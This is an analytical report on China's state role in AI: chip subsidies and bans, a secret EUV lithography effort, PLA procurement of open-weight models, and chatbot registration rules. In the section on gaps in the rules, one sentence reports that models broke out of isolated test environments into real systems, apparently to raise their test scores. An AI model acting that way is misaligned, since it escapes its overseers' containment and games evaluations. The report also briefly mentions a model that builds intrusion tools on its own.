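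The earlier phases of the Big Fund helped SMIC and the memory-chip maker YMTC expand. But in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained the fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, and several other executives connected with it. Officials and fund managers who invest public money in companies they know well have opportunities for corruption, and the state could not prevent corruption even in an industry it considered vital.

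The AI fund is small compared with the money that AI companies raise from other sources. AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30 percent of the national total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). This implies a national total of around 300 billion yuan for the six months, five times the AI fund's entire capital. State investors supplied some of that money, but the AI fund could have supplied only a small part of it.

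### Steering buyers towards Chinese chips

Local governments began by paying companies to choose domestic chips. In 2024, the city of Beijing proposed subsidies for local firms that bought Chinese-made processors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Technology companies had complained about running costs, because Chinese chips needed roughly 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's to produce the same output. With the full discount, a centre using Chinese chips would pay about 65 to 75 percent of what it would pay to power Nvidia chips at the normal price. The discount does not address the chips' lower performance or the work of rewriting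 software for them.

The central government has relied more on prohibitions. According to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, the government required data centres in August 2025 to buy at least half of their chips from domestic suppliers, and by November it had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded projects. Builders of centres less than 30 percent complete reportedly had to remove any Nvidia, AMD or Intel chips they had already installed.

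Under the draft plan of June 2026, domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology in the new network. In May, nine types of Chinese AI chip had passed a government security review, which made them easier to sell to sensitive industries. The United States had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, but Nvidia had not begun deliveries by early June. Bloomberg takes the delay as a sign that Beijing increasingly trusts domestic chips, though Beijing may also want to protect their makers.

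The chipmakers cannot yet supply everything the state wants. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025. SMIC, which manufactures them, was using more than 93 percent of its capacity, and Chinese suppliers could not provide enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that domestic suppliers will meet about 76 percent of China's demand for AI chips in 2030. The government might therefore have to choose between meeting its 80 percent target and building as many centres as it wants.

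These rules give the state strong control over data centres it pays for, and less over private companies. DeepSeek was free to return to Nvidia's chips after trying Huawei's. In the bomb programme, the Second Ministry could take instruments from factories that had other customers. Today the state subsidises one supplier and shuts out another, but the leading developers still get most of their computing power themselves.

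### How large the shortage is

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had about 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that, in remarks leaked in July, Liang said Chinese AI was six to 18 months behind, mainly because it lacked computing power rather than talent. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leak led the company to suspend its fundraising for a time. Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

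The 5 percent figure is hard to reconcile with official statistics. China reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second, and the reported total equals roughly 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, running at their theoretical maximum. If that were 5 percent of the American total, the United States would have the equivalent of more than 40 million H100s, which is probably more than it has. Liang may have counted only machines suitable for training large models, or the official figure may include a lot of capacity that can't be used for such training.

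China's big technology companies spent less than $40 billion on AI in 2025, compared with at least $350 billion for the four largest American ones. Bloomberg puts the American companies' planned spending for 2026 at $725 billion. The draft Chinese plan would add about $59 billion a year. Chinese data centres are cheaper to build, so the gap in buildings and power supply is smaller than the gap in spending, but each Chinese chip does less computation.

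The shortage makes it more significant that China has not merged its laboratories. A government that wanted the best possible model above all else would have a strong reason to put its best chips in one place, as the planners of 1961 put everything into the uranium plant at Lanzhou. China can build large clusters, and had put its first cluster of 100,000 domestic chips into use by July 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). Yet the companies still train their models on separate machines and duplicate some of the work, which uses up scarce computing power.

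### The secret lithography programme

Within the AI industry, the state comes closest to its old methods in chipmaking. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that sells EUV machines, has never sold one to a customer in China, because the United States has pressed the Dutch government since 2018 to prevent it. SMIC therefore makes Huawei's AI chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

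Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers of Chinese origin, many of them recently retired. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and recognised former colleagues at the laboratory who were also using aliases. Nobody outside the compound was allowed to know what the team was building or that they were there.

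Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes involving thousands of engineers. Its employees on chip teams often sleep at their workplace and may not go home during the working week. Managers keep the teams apart, so each knows little about the others' work. A separate group of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and rebuilds components of ASML machines. A camera films each desk, and workers who reassemble a part receive a bonus.

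According to Reuters, the government runs the EUV project, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on its progress. The project is part of a semiconductor strategy that state media have said is overseen by Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission. His commission seems to leave AI developers alone, but he oversees a chip effort that closely resembles a weapons programme.

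The foreign-trained engineers play a role similar to that of the Soviet advisers and the scientists who returned to China in the 1950s. Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. But the state has to attract these engineers, whereas it could simply assign Shijie Wei to Base 221. Since 2019 it has offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and help buying a home. Some recruits reportedly received Chinese passports while keeping their foreign citizenship, although China officially forbids dual nationality.

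Most of these details come from a few anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the government commented. But according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography.

The programme had not produced a working chip by August 2026, as James reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The government aims to make chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but the team has struggled to obtain mirrors and other optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

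In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed an EUV light source that it said was made of 90 percent domestic components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it had an output of 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts, because printing each wafer takes too long with a weak source. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points out that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that publicity can bring in more funding.

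China has made more practical progress on the older DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion machines, the advanced type of DUV, in July 2026. James puts output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pushing SMIC to use their tools. The leading Chinese machine contains Zeiss lenses, which Zeiss sells only to ASML.

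### Why lithography suits central direction

China's planners know what an EUV machine has to do because ASML already sells one. They can specify the power of the light, the accuracy of the mirrors and the number of wafers per hour, then give each problem to a different institute. The Changchun Institute of Optics, for example, worked out how to bring the light into the prototype's optical system. If one part fails, the engineers can see which one. China's nuclear bomb programme also had a clear goal that planners could divide into separate problems.

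Such machines also have very few buyers, because only makers of advanced chips need them, and in China these are mainly SMIC and factories connected with Huawei. With so few customers, the state can arrange in advance for one of them to use an inferior first version. Toolmakers improve their machines by working with the factories that run them, but a chipmaker that could buy from ASML would have little reason to accept a worse Chinese tool.

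Private investors would also have to wait a long time for a return. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers first sold chips made with EUV almost two decades later. A government can fund the work through such a delay for the sake of security.

Developers of AI models have a less certain target. They can copy a method that an American laboratory has published, but they do not know which change will produce the next improvement, so trying many approaches at once is worth some duplication. They also learn a great deal from millions of users, who soon switch to another company's model if it is better. A central planner choosing one laboratory in 2022 would probably have picked a member of the AI national team.

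Even in lithography, knowing what to build does not guarantee success. A lithography machine must print thousands of wafers a week for years with very few errors, at a price a chipmaker can afford, whereas the first bomb had to explode only once and its cost hardly mattered. Central direction may therefore help more with building a prototype than with turning it into a commercial machine. A Chinese DUV machine announced a few years ago attracted much attention, but Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University told the Korea Herald that he had yet to hear of its use in mass production.

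The programme shows that the Chinese state can still organise secret work under central direction, so the lack of such a project for AI models is probably a choice. It also shows that China can keep a large technical project out of the news for years. That makes a hidden AI project somewhat more believable, although Reuters eventually found people willing to talk about this one.

### The bomb's cost at today's scale

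If China spent the same share of its output on AI as it spent on its nuclear weapons programme from 1955 to 1964, it would spend about 1.2 trillion yuan ($180 billion) a year. *China Builds the Bomb*, by Lewis and Xue, estimates that the programme cost about 10.7 billion yuan over those ten years, in 1957 prices. That was about 0.87 percent of China's total output for the period, which official statistics put at roughly 1,236 billion yuan. The 1.2 trillion figure is the same share of China's 2025 output, which was about 140 trillion yuan.

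The table compares this with identifiable state spending on AI and chips. It assumes that both funds invest all their money over five years, though they will probably take longer.

| Item | Billion yuan a year | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb's share of output, applied to 2025 | 1,200 | The programme's true cost, and official output figures for a planned economy |
| Draft data centre plan | 400 | The plan may change, and includes some bank loans and private capital |
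| Third phase of the Big Fund | 69 | Much of it will go to chips that have nothing to do with AI |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 12 | The pace of investment |
| Vouchers in Shanghai and Shenzhen | 1.5 | Many other cities have schemes, and firms may not use the full budgets |
| Identifiable state spending | about 480 | Leaves out military AI, university research, power discounts and most local subsidies |

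On these figures, the state would spend about 40 percent as much on AI as it would if AI received the bomb programme's share of output. Without the draft plan, identifiable spending falls to about 83 billion yuan a year, or 7 percent of what that share would imply. The table leaves out the shares that state investors bought in DeepSeek in October 2026 because that was a single transaction. Including their 28.5 billion yuan would raise the 7 percent to about 9 percent.

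The estimate of the bomb's cost could easily be wrong by a large factor. The state set the prices of materials and labour, and much of what the programme took from other ministries may never have appeared in its accounts. If the true cost was twice as high, the modern equivalent would be 2.4 trillion yuan a year, and spending that includes the draft plan would be 20 percent of that. A ten-year average also understates the peak, since the programme spent little at first and output fell sharply after 1960.

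Even with the draft plan in place, the state would need to have another 700 billion yuan a year in hidden AI spending to match the bomb's share. That is more than twice what China's large technology companies spent on AI in 2025.

The final cost of the AI spending to the state could be well below the sums in the table, because the funds hope to sell their shares at a profit and China Mobile will charge customers to use its data centres. The bomb programme had no such income. Its 10.7 billion yuan also leaves out the missiles and the satellite, and including them would raise the share of output that the weapons programmes took.

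## Military-civil fusion: how the armed forces obtain AI from companies

The PLA uses AI models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies made for civilian customers, and often pays smaller contractors to adapt them. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which moves technology, people and capital between the civilian economy and the armed forces, encourages such purchases. In public procurement records, the PLA mostly behaves like an ordinary buyer, although American officials have described the policy as a legal duty on every Chinese company to share technology with the military.

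### A policy that changed direction

China's nuclear and missile industries began as military organisations and only later looked for civilian business. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the firms more efficient. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the direction later reversed. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and under Xi Jinping its main aim became letting the armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities.

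China modelled military-civil fusion partly on the United States. In 2015 Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, called for a military-industrial complex like the American one, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese President Xi Jinping to head new commission*. Xi made fusion a national strategy the same year. In January 2017 the party created a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, headed by Xi, to decide and coordinate major questions about fusion. The provinces then set up their own commissions.

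With Xi as its director, this commission had a more senior leader than Zhou Enlai's commission for the bomb. But its task was to get thousands of companies, universities and military units to cooperate in fields from shipping to space, rather than to deliver a single product. Some people also used the policy's name for their own purposes. Xinhua's *China further regulates military-civilian integration* (2017) reports that the commission forbade private associations from putting the name in their titles. The associations also needed approval to call themselves a "bureau" or "committee", because people might mistake them for state or military bodies. The bomb programme was secret, so nobody could have used its name this way.

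### Why officials stopped using the phrase

Xi seems to have last mentioned military-civil fusion in public in 2019. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, notes that the five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 omit it. The most likely reason is American pressure. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo attacked the policy in speeches, and in 2020 the Trump administration cited it when restricting visas and investment. "We made it radioactive," Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council at the time, told The Wire China for its 2024 article *China's Military-Civil Defusion*.

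The organisations survived, and the party's charter still listed military-civil fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision. The commission in Shandong province was still at work in 2025. A laboratory in Qingdao that develops submarine-detection technology with the navy dropped the phrase from its name and carried on. Guangdong's five-year plan of 2021 hardly mentions the policy, but an appendix lists a forthcoming provincial plan for its "deep development". The article in The Diplomat infers from this that an unpublished national plan almost certainly exists, which is plausible, though one provincial appendix is thin evidence.

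Officials now speak of an "integrated national strategic system", or national strategic integration. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, published by the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, describes this as a broader and bolder successor to fusion. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, cautions that outsiders know little about its ultimate objectives. In a 2023 speech to military delegates, Xi listed priorities including technological self-reliance, a stronger defence industry and larger strategic reserves. Much of the change is probably in vocabulary, because the commission created in 2017 also oversees the new effort and an integrated strategic system was already the stated goal of fusion.

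### From a tender to a closed network

Publicly traceable purchases start when a PLA unit posts a request on the military's procurement website, which carries around 25,000 notices a day. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Among other things, units wanted software to support commanders' decisions, algorithms to combine data from different sources, and better sensors. According to CSET's summary of the research, published under the same title, the PLA favours prototypes and short deadlines. This suits contractors that can adapt an existing model instead of training one.

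Bidders must also qualify. Chinese arms suppliers have traditionally needed separate approvals for secrecy, quality, production and a place on the military's register of suppliers. Getting these takes time and money, which favours established state firms, but private companies can obtain them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* gives the example of Shanxi 100 Trust, a private computer maker that is allowed to work on classified projects and has won one of the largest PLA contracts for equipment to run DeepSeek.

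The unit then chooses a winner and publishes an award notice, usually with the price. Even a small contract can be worth winning, because a supplier that performs well may be invited to later competitions or get work without competing, and these non-public contracts can pay better than civilian sales.

Next, the contractor downloads the model's weights, installs them on the unit's servers and connects the model to the unit's documents and databases. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialised material, such as military reports. 100 Trust mainly uses Huawei processors and AI chips in its machines.

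Finally, staff use the model on a network not connected to the internet. The developer does not see their questions and cannot switch the model off. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that this is one reason the government tolerates open weights. Only a user that holds the weights can run and fine-tune a model entirely offline on classified data.

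The table gives examples of what units have asked for. Those from 2025 come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The others come from the two House committees' report of November 2026, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
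| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, which the unit could adapt | GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber range, where staff practise "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek |
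| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on an internal network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

The House report also cites a 10 July notice for a cyber range. The notice repeats the same two phrases about attack and penetration, and may belong to a later stage of the March 2025 project. A notice shows what a unit wanted, but not what it received or whether the system worked. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. According to Notebookcheck, the earliest reported uses were in military hospitals, the armed police and the offices that plan for mobilisation.

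### Military use without the developer's help

A PLA unit can get Qwen without the developer's cooperation, or even its knowledge. The House inquiry found an American parallel in Airbnb, which runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one.

Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence, judges that the PLA has very likely adapted models from Meta, OpenAI and the international research project BigScience, as well as Chinese models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100 chips planned to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made its R1 model of that size by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so the laboratory probably planned to use a partly American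 model. The PLA's use of a company's model is therefore not enough to show that the company works for the Chinese armed forces.

A tender that names a model is therefore weak evidence of a military AI programme. Stronger evidence would be a developer training a model to military requirements, sending engineers to a PLA unit or giving the PLA models that other customers could not have. The weapons programmes routinely did the equivalent, because the designers of the bomb worked for the state.

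### Who wins the contracts

The best public data come from CSET's 2025 study of PLA award notices. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related notices published between January 2023 and December 2024, using keyword searches and a language model to sort them, and checked part of the results by hand. They found 1,560 winners and closely examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts. They counted a company as a "nontraditional vendor" if it reported no state ownership.

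| Type of supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Total value of their contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either other group. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. But state companies won about 63 percent of the money, and eleven of the fifteen suppliers with the most contracts were state companies or research institutions with defence ties. The state electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any company. iFlytek Digital, a speech and language company whose owners include executives of its former parent, iFlytek, was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20.

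Some of the supposedly independent vendors have ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies reported about themselves, and they expect many to have indirect or hidden state links. Sichuan Tengden, for instance, was founded by a former senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute and received investment from two provincial-level governments. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a complete combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a whole weapon system.

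State companies won 63 percent of the contracts they bid for, and nontraditional vendors won 61 percent. These similar rates seem to contradict the usual view that state arms makers face little competition, but the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so the data omit private companies that ranked lower or never qualified.

The sample also leaves out classified contracts and is missing part of the record for early 2023. McFaul and colleagues use a broad definition of AI that includes drones, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language models, and their sample ends in December 2024, a few weeks before DeepSeek released R1. The study therefore covers the PLA's AI suppliers in general rather than the PLA's use of frontier models. None of the private vendors it profiles is among the seven leading model developers.

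The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled only $535.5 million over two years, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek alone raised in October 2026. Secret contracts could add a great deal, but the public ones could not have funded even one frontier laboratory. The armed forces were the bomb programme's only customer, whereas in AI they buy or adapt products that companies developed with money from other sources. AI is therefore a mixed case on the question of whether the PLA is the first customer.

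### How far the PLA relies on DeepSeek

The PLA favoured DeepSeek's models in 2025. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement documents over about six months for tools using DeepSeek's models. A Reuters investigation published in Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and only one naming Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

Private companies won most of the DeepSeek-related contracts that Jamestown examined, perhaps because they react faster than state firms. Most of these companies were contractors that built DeepSeek's models into military systems, so the contracts are not evidence that DeepSeek itself sells to the PLA.

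Military researchers have written optimistically about DeepSeek's models. According to a paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, DeepSeek's design cut the energy used in training by about 40 percent compared with systems like GPT-4. Other researchers want to use the models to interpret radar signals or guide drones where enemy jamming has cut communications. But researchers at an army artillery academy warn that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. They still prefer it to R1 for small vehicles because they consider it more compact, which is odd because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two have the same number of parameters. Other evaluations report unstable response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

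By 2026 the PLA was looking at more suppliers. The May 2026 project required models from four competing companies to work on the same internal network, which suggests that the PLA wanted them to be interchangeable so that it would not depend on any one company. This is sensible purchasing, but very different from the weapons programmes, where one institute designed the bomb.

### Visits to Z.ai's headquarters

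The most direct evidence of contact between the PLA and a leading developer concerns Z.ai. The House committees wrote in an annex to their report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees judged with "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a line of contact between the bureau and Z.ai.

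The bureau has an obvious reason to be interested. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could by itself build complete tools for breaking into computers. But the unit could have downloaded that model, so if its people kept coming back, they may have wanted something more, such as technical help, a version without safeguards or an unreleased model. They may also have been recruiting, or checking the company's security.

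The public account does not reveal what the visitors discussed, so it does not settle which of these is true. The report's classified annex may contain more. If Z.ai does help the bureau with cyber operations, that would be real military cooperation by a frontier developer, but it would not put Z.ai's research under military command.

The companies have said little, and mostly to deny the accusations. In January 2025 Z.ai denied an American accusation that it was aiding China's military modernisation, saying it had no factual basis. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to. DeepSeek did not respond. That autumn DeepSeek, Alibaba and the state arms maker Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions about the tenders, and Huawei declined to comment on military use of its chips.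 In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the PLA against American targets. Alibaba called the claims nonsense. These denials are weak evidence on their own, because a company that did help the PLA would have strong reasons to hide it from foreign customers and investors.

### Two views of how well fusion works

Pence and Pompeo said that Chinese law obliged companies to share their technology with the armed forces. On this view, China's private sector is really a part of the defence industry that also serves civilians. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, similarly says that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector".

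CNAS's sources for that sentence include *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 policy brief by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai. The brief gives it only limited support. Kania and Laskai found the policy fragmented and often unsuccessful, and argued that Chinese leaders kept calling for fusion because the barriers between the military and civilian sectors were still high. The China Project's *The myths and realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion program* (2023), an interview with Kania, discusses how American perceptions of the policy shaped the US response.

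In testimony to a congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), Kania nevertheless called the policy a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States, and thought it might have particular effect in new fields such as AI. McFaul and colleagues also take a middle position. They see signs that private companies now compete for military work, but cannot tell whether the policy caused this, because Chinese technology companies grew quickly in the same years and might have sought the military as a large new customer anyway.

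The procurement data fit Kania and Laskai's account better than Pompeo's. If every company had to hand over its technology, the PLA would have little need to publish tenders, compare bids and pay suppliers. Pompeo's account is more convincing as a warning about what the state could demand under its intelligence law, since a company could hardly refuse such a demand or discuss it publicly.

Whether military-civil fusion works matters less for open-weight models than for drones or sensors, because the PLA can benefit from DeepSeek's work even if the policy fails completely. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA will gain from any advance in China's civilian AI. They also believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, are developing China's most capable models.

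ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has sold access to Qwen 3 Max without releasing its weights. A PLA unit could not legitimately run these models on its own isolated network unless the company supplied the weights. If a unit were shown to have done so, that would be much stronger evidence of the company's cooperation with the armed forces than another tender naming DeepSeek.

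## The generative AI rules: what must be registered and what is left free

A Chinese company has to register a chatbot before offering it to the public in mainland China, but it can train a model, test it or use it in its own offices without registering it. In the bomb programme, by contrast, the state closed off the research and the public never used the product. Regulators designed the AI rules mainly to control what people read and watch. Official documents have since begun to treat powerful models as a danger in themselves, but so far these documents consist mostly of advice and promises of future laws.

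### From news feeds to chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, started by regulating the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see on apps such as Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform. The party worried that personalised feeds would replace the top stories it had approved. From March 2022 platforms had to promote "positive energy", be more open about their algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Singer and Sheehan consider many of these provisions too vague to enforce, though platforms did add the option to turn off recommendations. The rules also created a compulsory register of algorithms, and running it taught officials what to ask AI companies.

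Rules on synthetic media, including deepfakes, followed in January 2023. Providers had to label what their software produced and check users' real names. By then ChatGPT had been out for several weeks, and the regulator soon began drafting more rules.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and are still the basis for registering chatbots. The April draft required developers to ensure that all training data and outputs were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer could do. Under the final text, developers need only take "effective measures" to improve these qualities in the training data.

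A provider is responsible for its chatbot's output as the producer of that content. The output must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion, separatism or terrorism. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct violations, and block foreign services that break the rules.

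Providers also may not unlawfully share users' questions with others. If DeepSeek and Moonshot sent their users' conversations to Claude, as Anthropic alleged in September 2026, they may well have broken this rule. The inquiry into the two companies therefore looks more like ordinary enforcement than a new security measure.

Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a metadata tag. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI that commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power. The article also calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but does not set any test that a model must pass.

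The regulator has also drafted rules for chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The December 2025 draft would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide. In autumn 2026 the regulator was listing these "human-like" services as a separate category.

### How a chatbot gets registered

Generative AI services must be registered if they can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot. A start-up in Hangzhou that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on its own model, for example, needs central registration in Beijing, which it applies for through the provincial internet office. If its app used another company's registered model instead, the provincial office could register it locally.

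The start-up first has to assess its own product. The method comes from TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards that works with the regulator. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements* of February 2024 turned the general wording of the Interim Measures into numbers, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 follows the same method. The 2024 document set these thresholds:

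| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all the listed risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
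| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The company must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. The main question bank covers 31 risks, starting with political ones such as inciting subversion, followed by discrimination, commercial offences and violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last test in the table includes acceptable questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

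The start-up sends its assessment to the provincial office, which can test the chatbot before passing the application to Beijing. The central regulator runs its own checks. According to Singer and Sheehan, its specialist teams concentrate on whether chatbots respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions. If the application succeeds, the start-up receives a registration number, which it has to display with the model's name in the app or on the product's page.

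The regulator registered 64 services centrally in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Its latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026. The regulator added 133 of these in September and October, including one human-like service and three that run on phones. Most of the 1,245 are not frontier models, since only a few dozen Chinese companies make competitive ones.

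Local registration is growing even faster. Provincial offices registered 68 apps in May and June (第一财经, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026), 133 in July and August (第一财经, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026), and 224 in September and October, which brought the total to 955. More companies are evidently building on models that others have already registered, which spares them most of the testing.

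### What the rules leave out

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek can therefore train its largest model without registering it, and a bank can use a chatbot internally. A PLA unit that runs Qwen on a closed network is not serving the public either. The export rules set a separate registration procedure for companies that send technology abroad.

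The Interim Measures do not mention publishing model weights. They regulate services, so a developer can presumably publish weights for anyone to download before its own Chinese chatbot is approved.

In the bomb programme, the state treated the knowledge as dangerous and hid much of it even from its own researchers. The chatbot rules exempt research and apply when a product reaches a large audience. The regulator publishes a list of registered services and requires companies to display their registration numbers. On secrecy and public use, the state treats AI under these rules much more like broadcasting or publishing than like nuclear weapons.

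This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is what a chatbot tells people. It makes less sense for a model that can break into computers, because such a model can do harm before its developer offers it to anyone. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that broke out of isolated test environments and entered real systems, apparently to improve their test scores. The Interim Measures do not regulate such testing as long as the public has no access to the model.

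### Does registration slow developers down?

Registration can delay a product, as it did Baidu's Ernie chatbot, which opened to the general public only at the end of August 2023. Singer and Sheehan call the requirements "highly burdensome" even after the regulator softened them, although the technical standards told companies what they had to do.

The delay has not kept Chinese developers from the frontier. Meinhardt and colleagues found that in December 2025, 22 open-weight models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American one on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. Three more strong models, all open-weight, had followed by September 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models worldwide on an independent index, according to Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026).

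These releases are stronger evidence about the research exemption than about registration. If a company can train a model and publish its weights without registering, registration can do little to slow that work. The burden falls on consumer products, and is probably heavier for a small start-up than for Alibaba. Nobody can tell from the record how many products companies postponed or abandoned, but Liang Wenfeng, in his leaked remarks to investors, blamed China's lag mainly on a lack of computing power.

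The regulator also seems to have grown less worried about chatbots. Singer and Sheehan suggest one reason is that a chatbot's forbidden remark about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a social media post can spread to millions. On this view, officials could approve services faster without giving up much control over public opinion. They may also have become confident that companies know how to pass the tests.

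### Official warnings about loss of control

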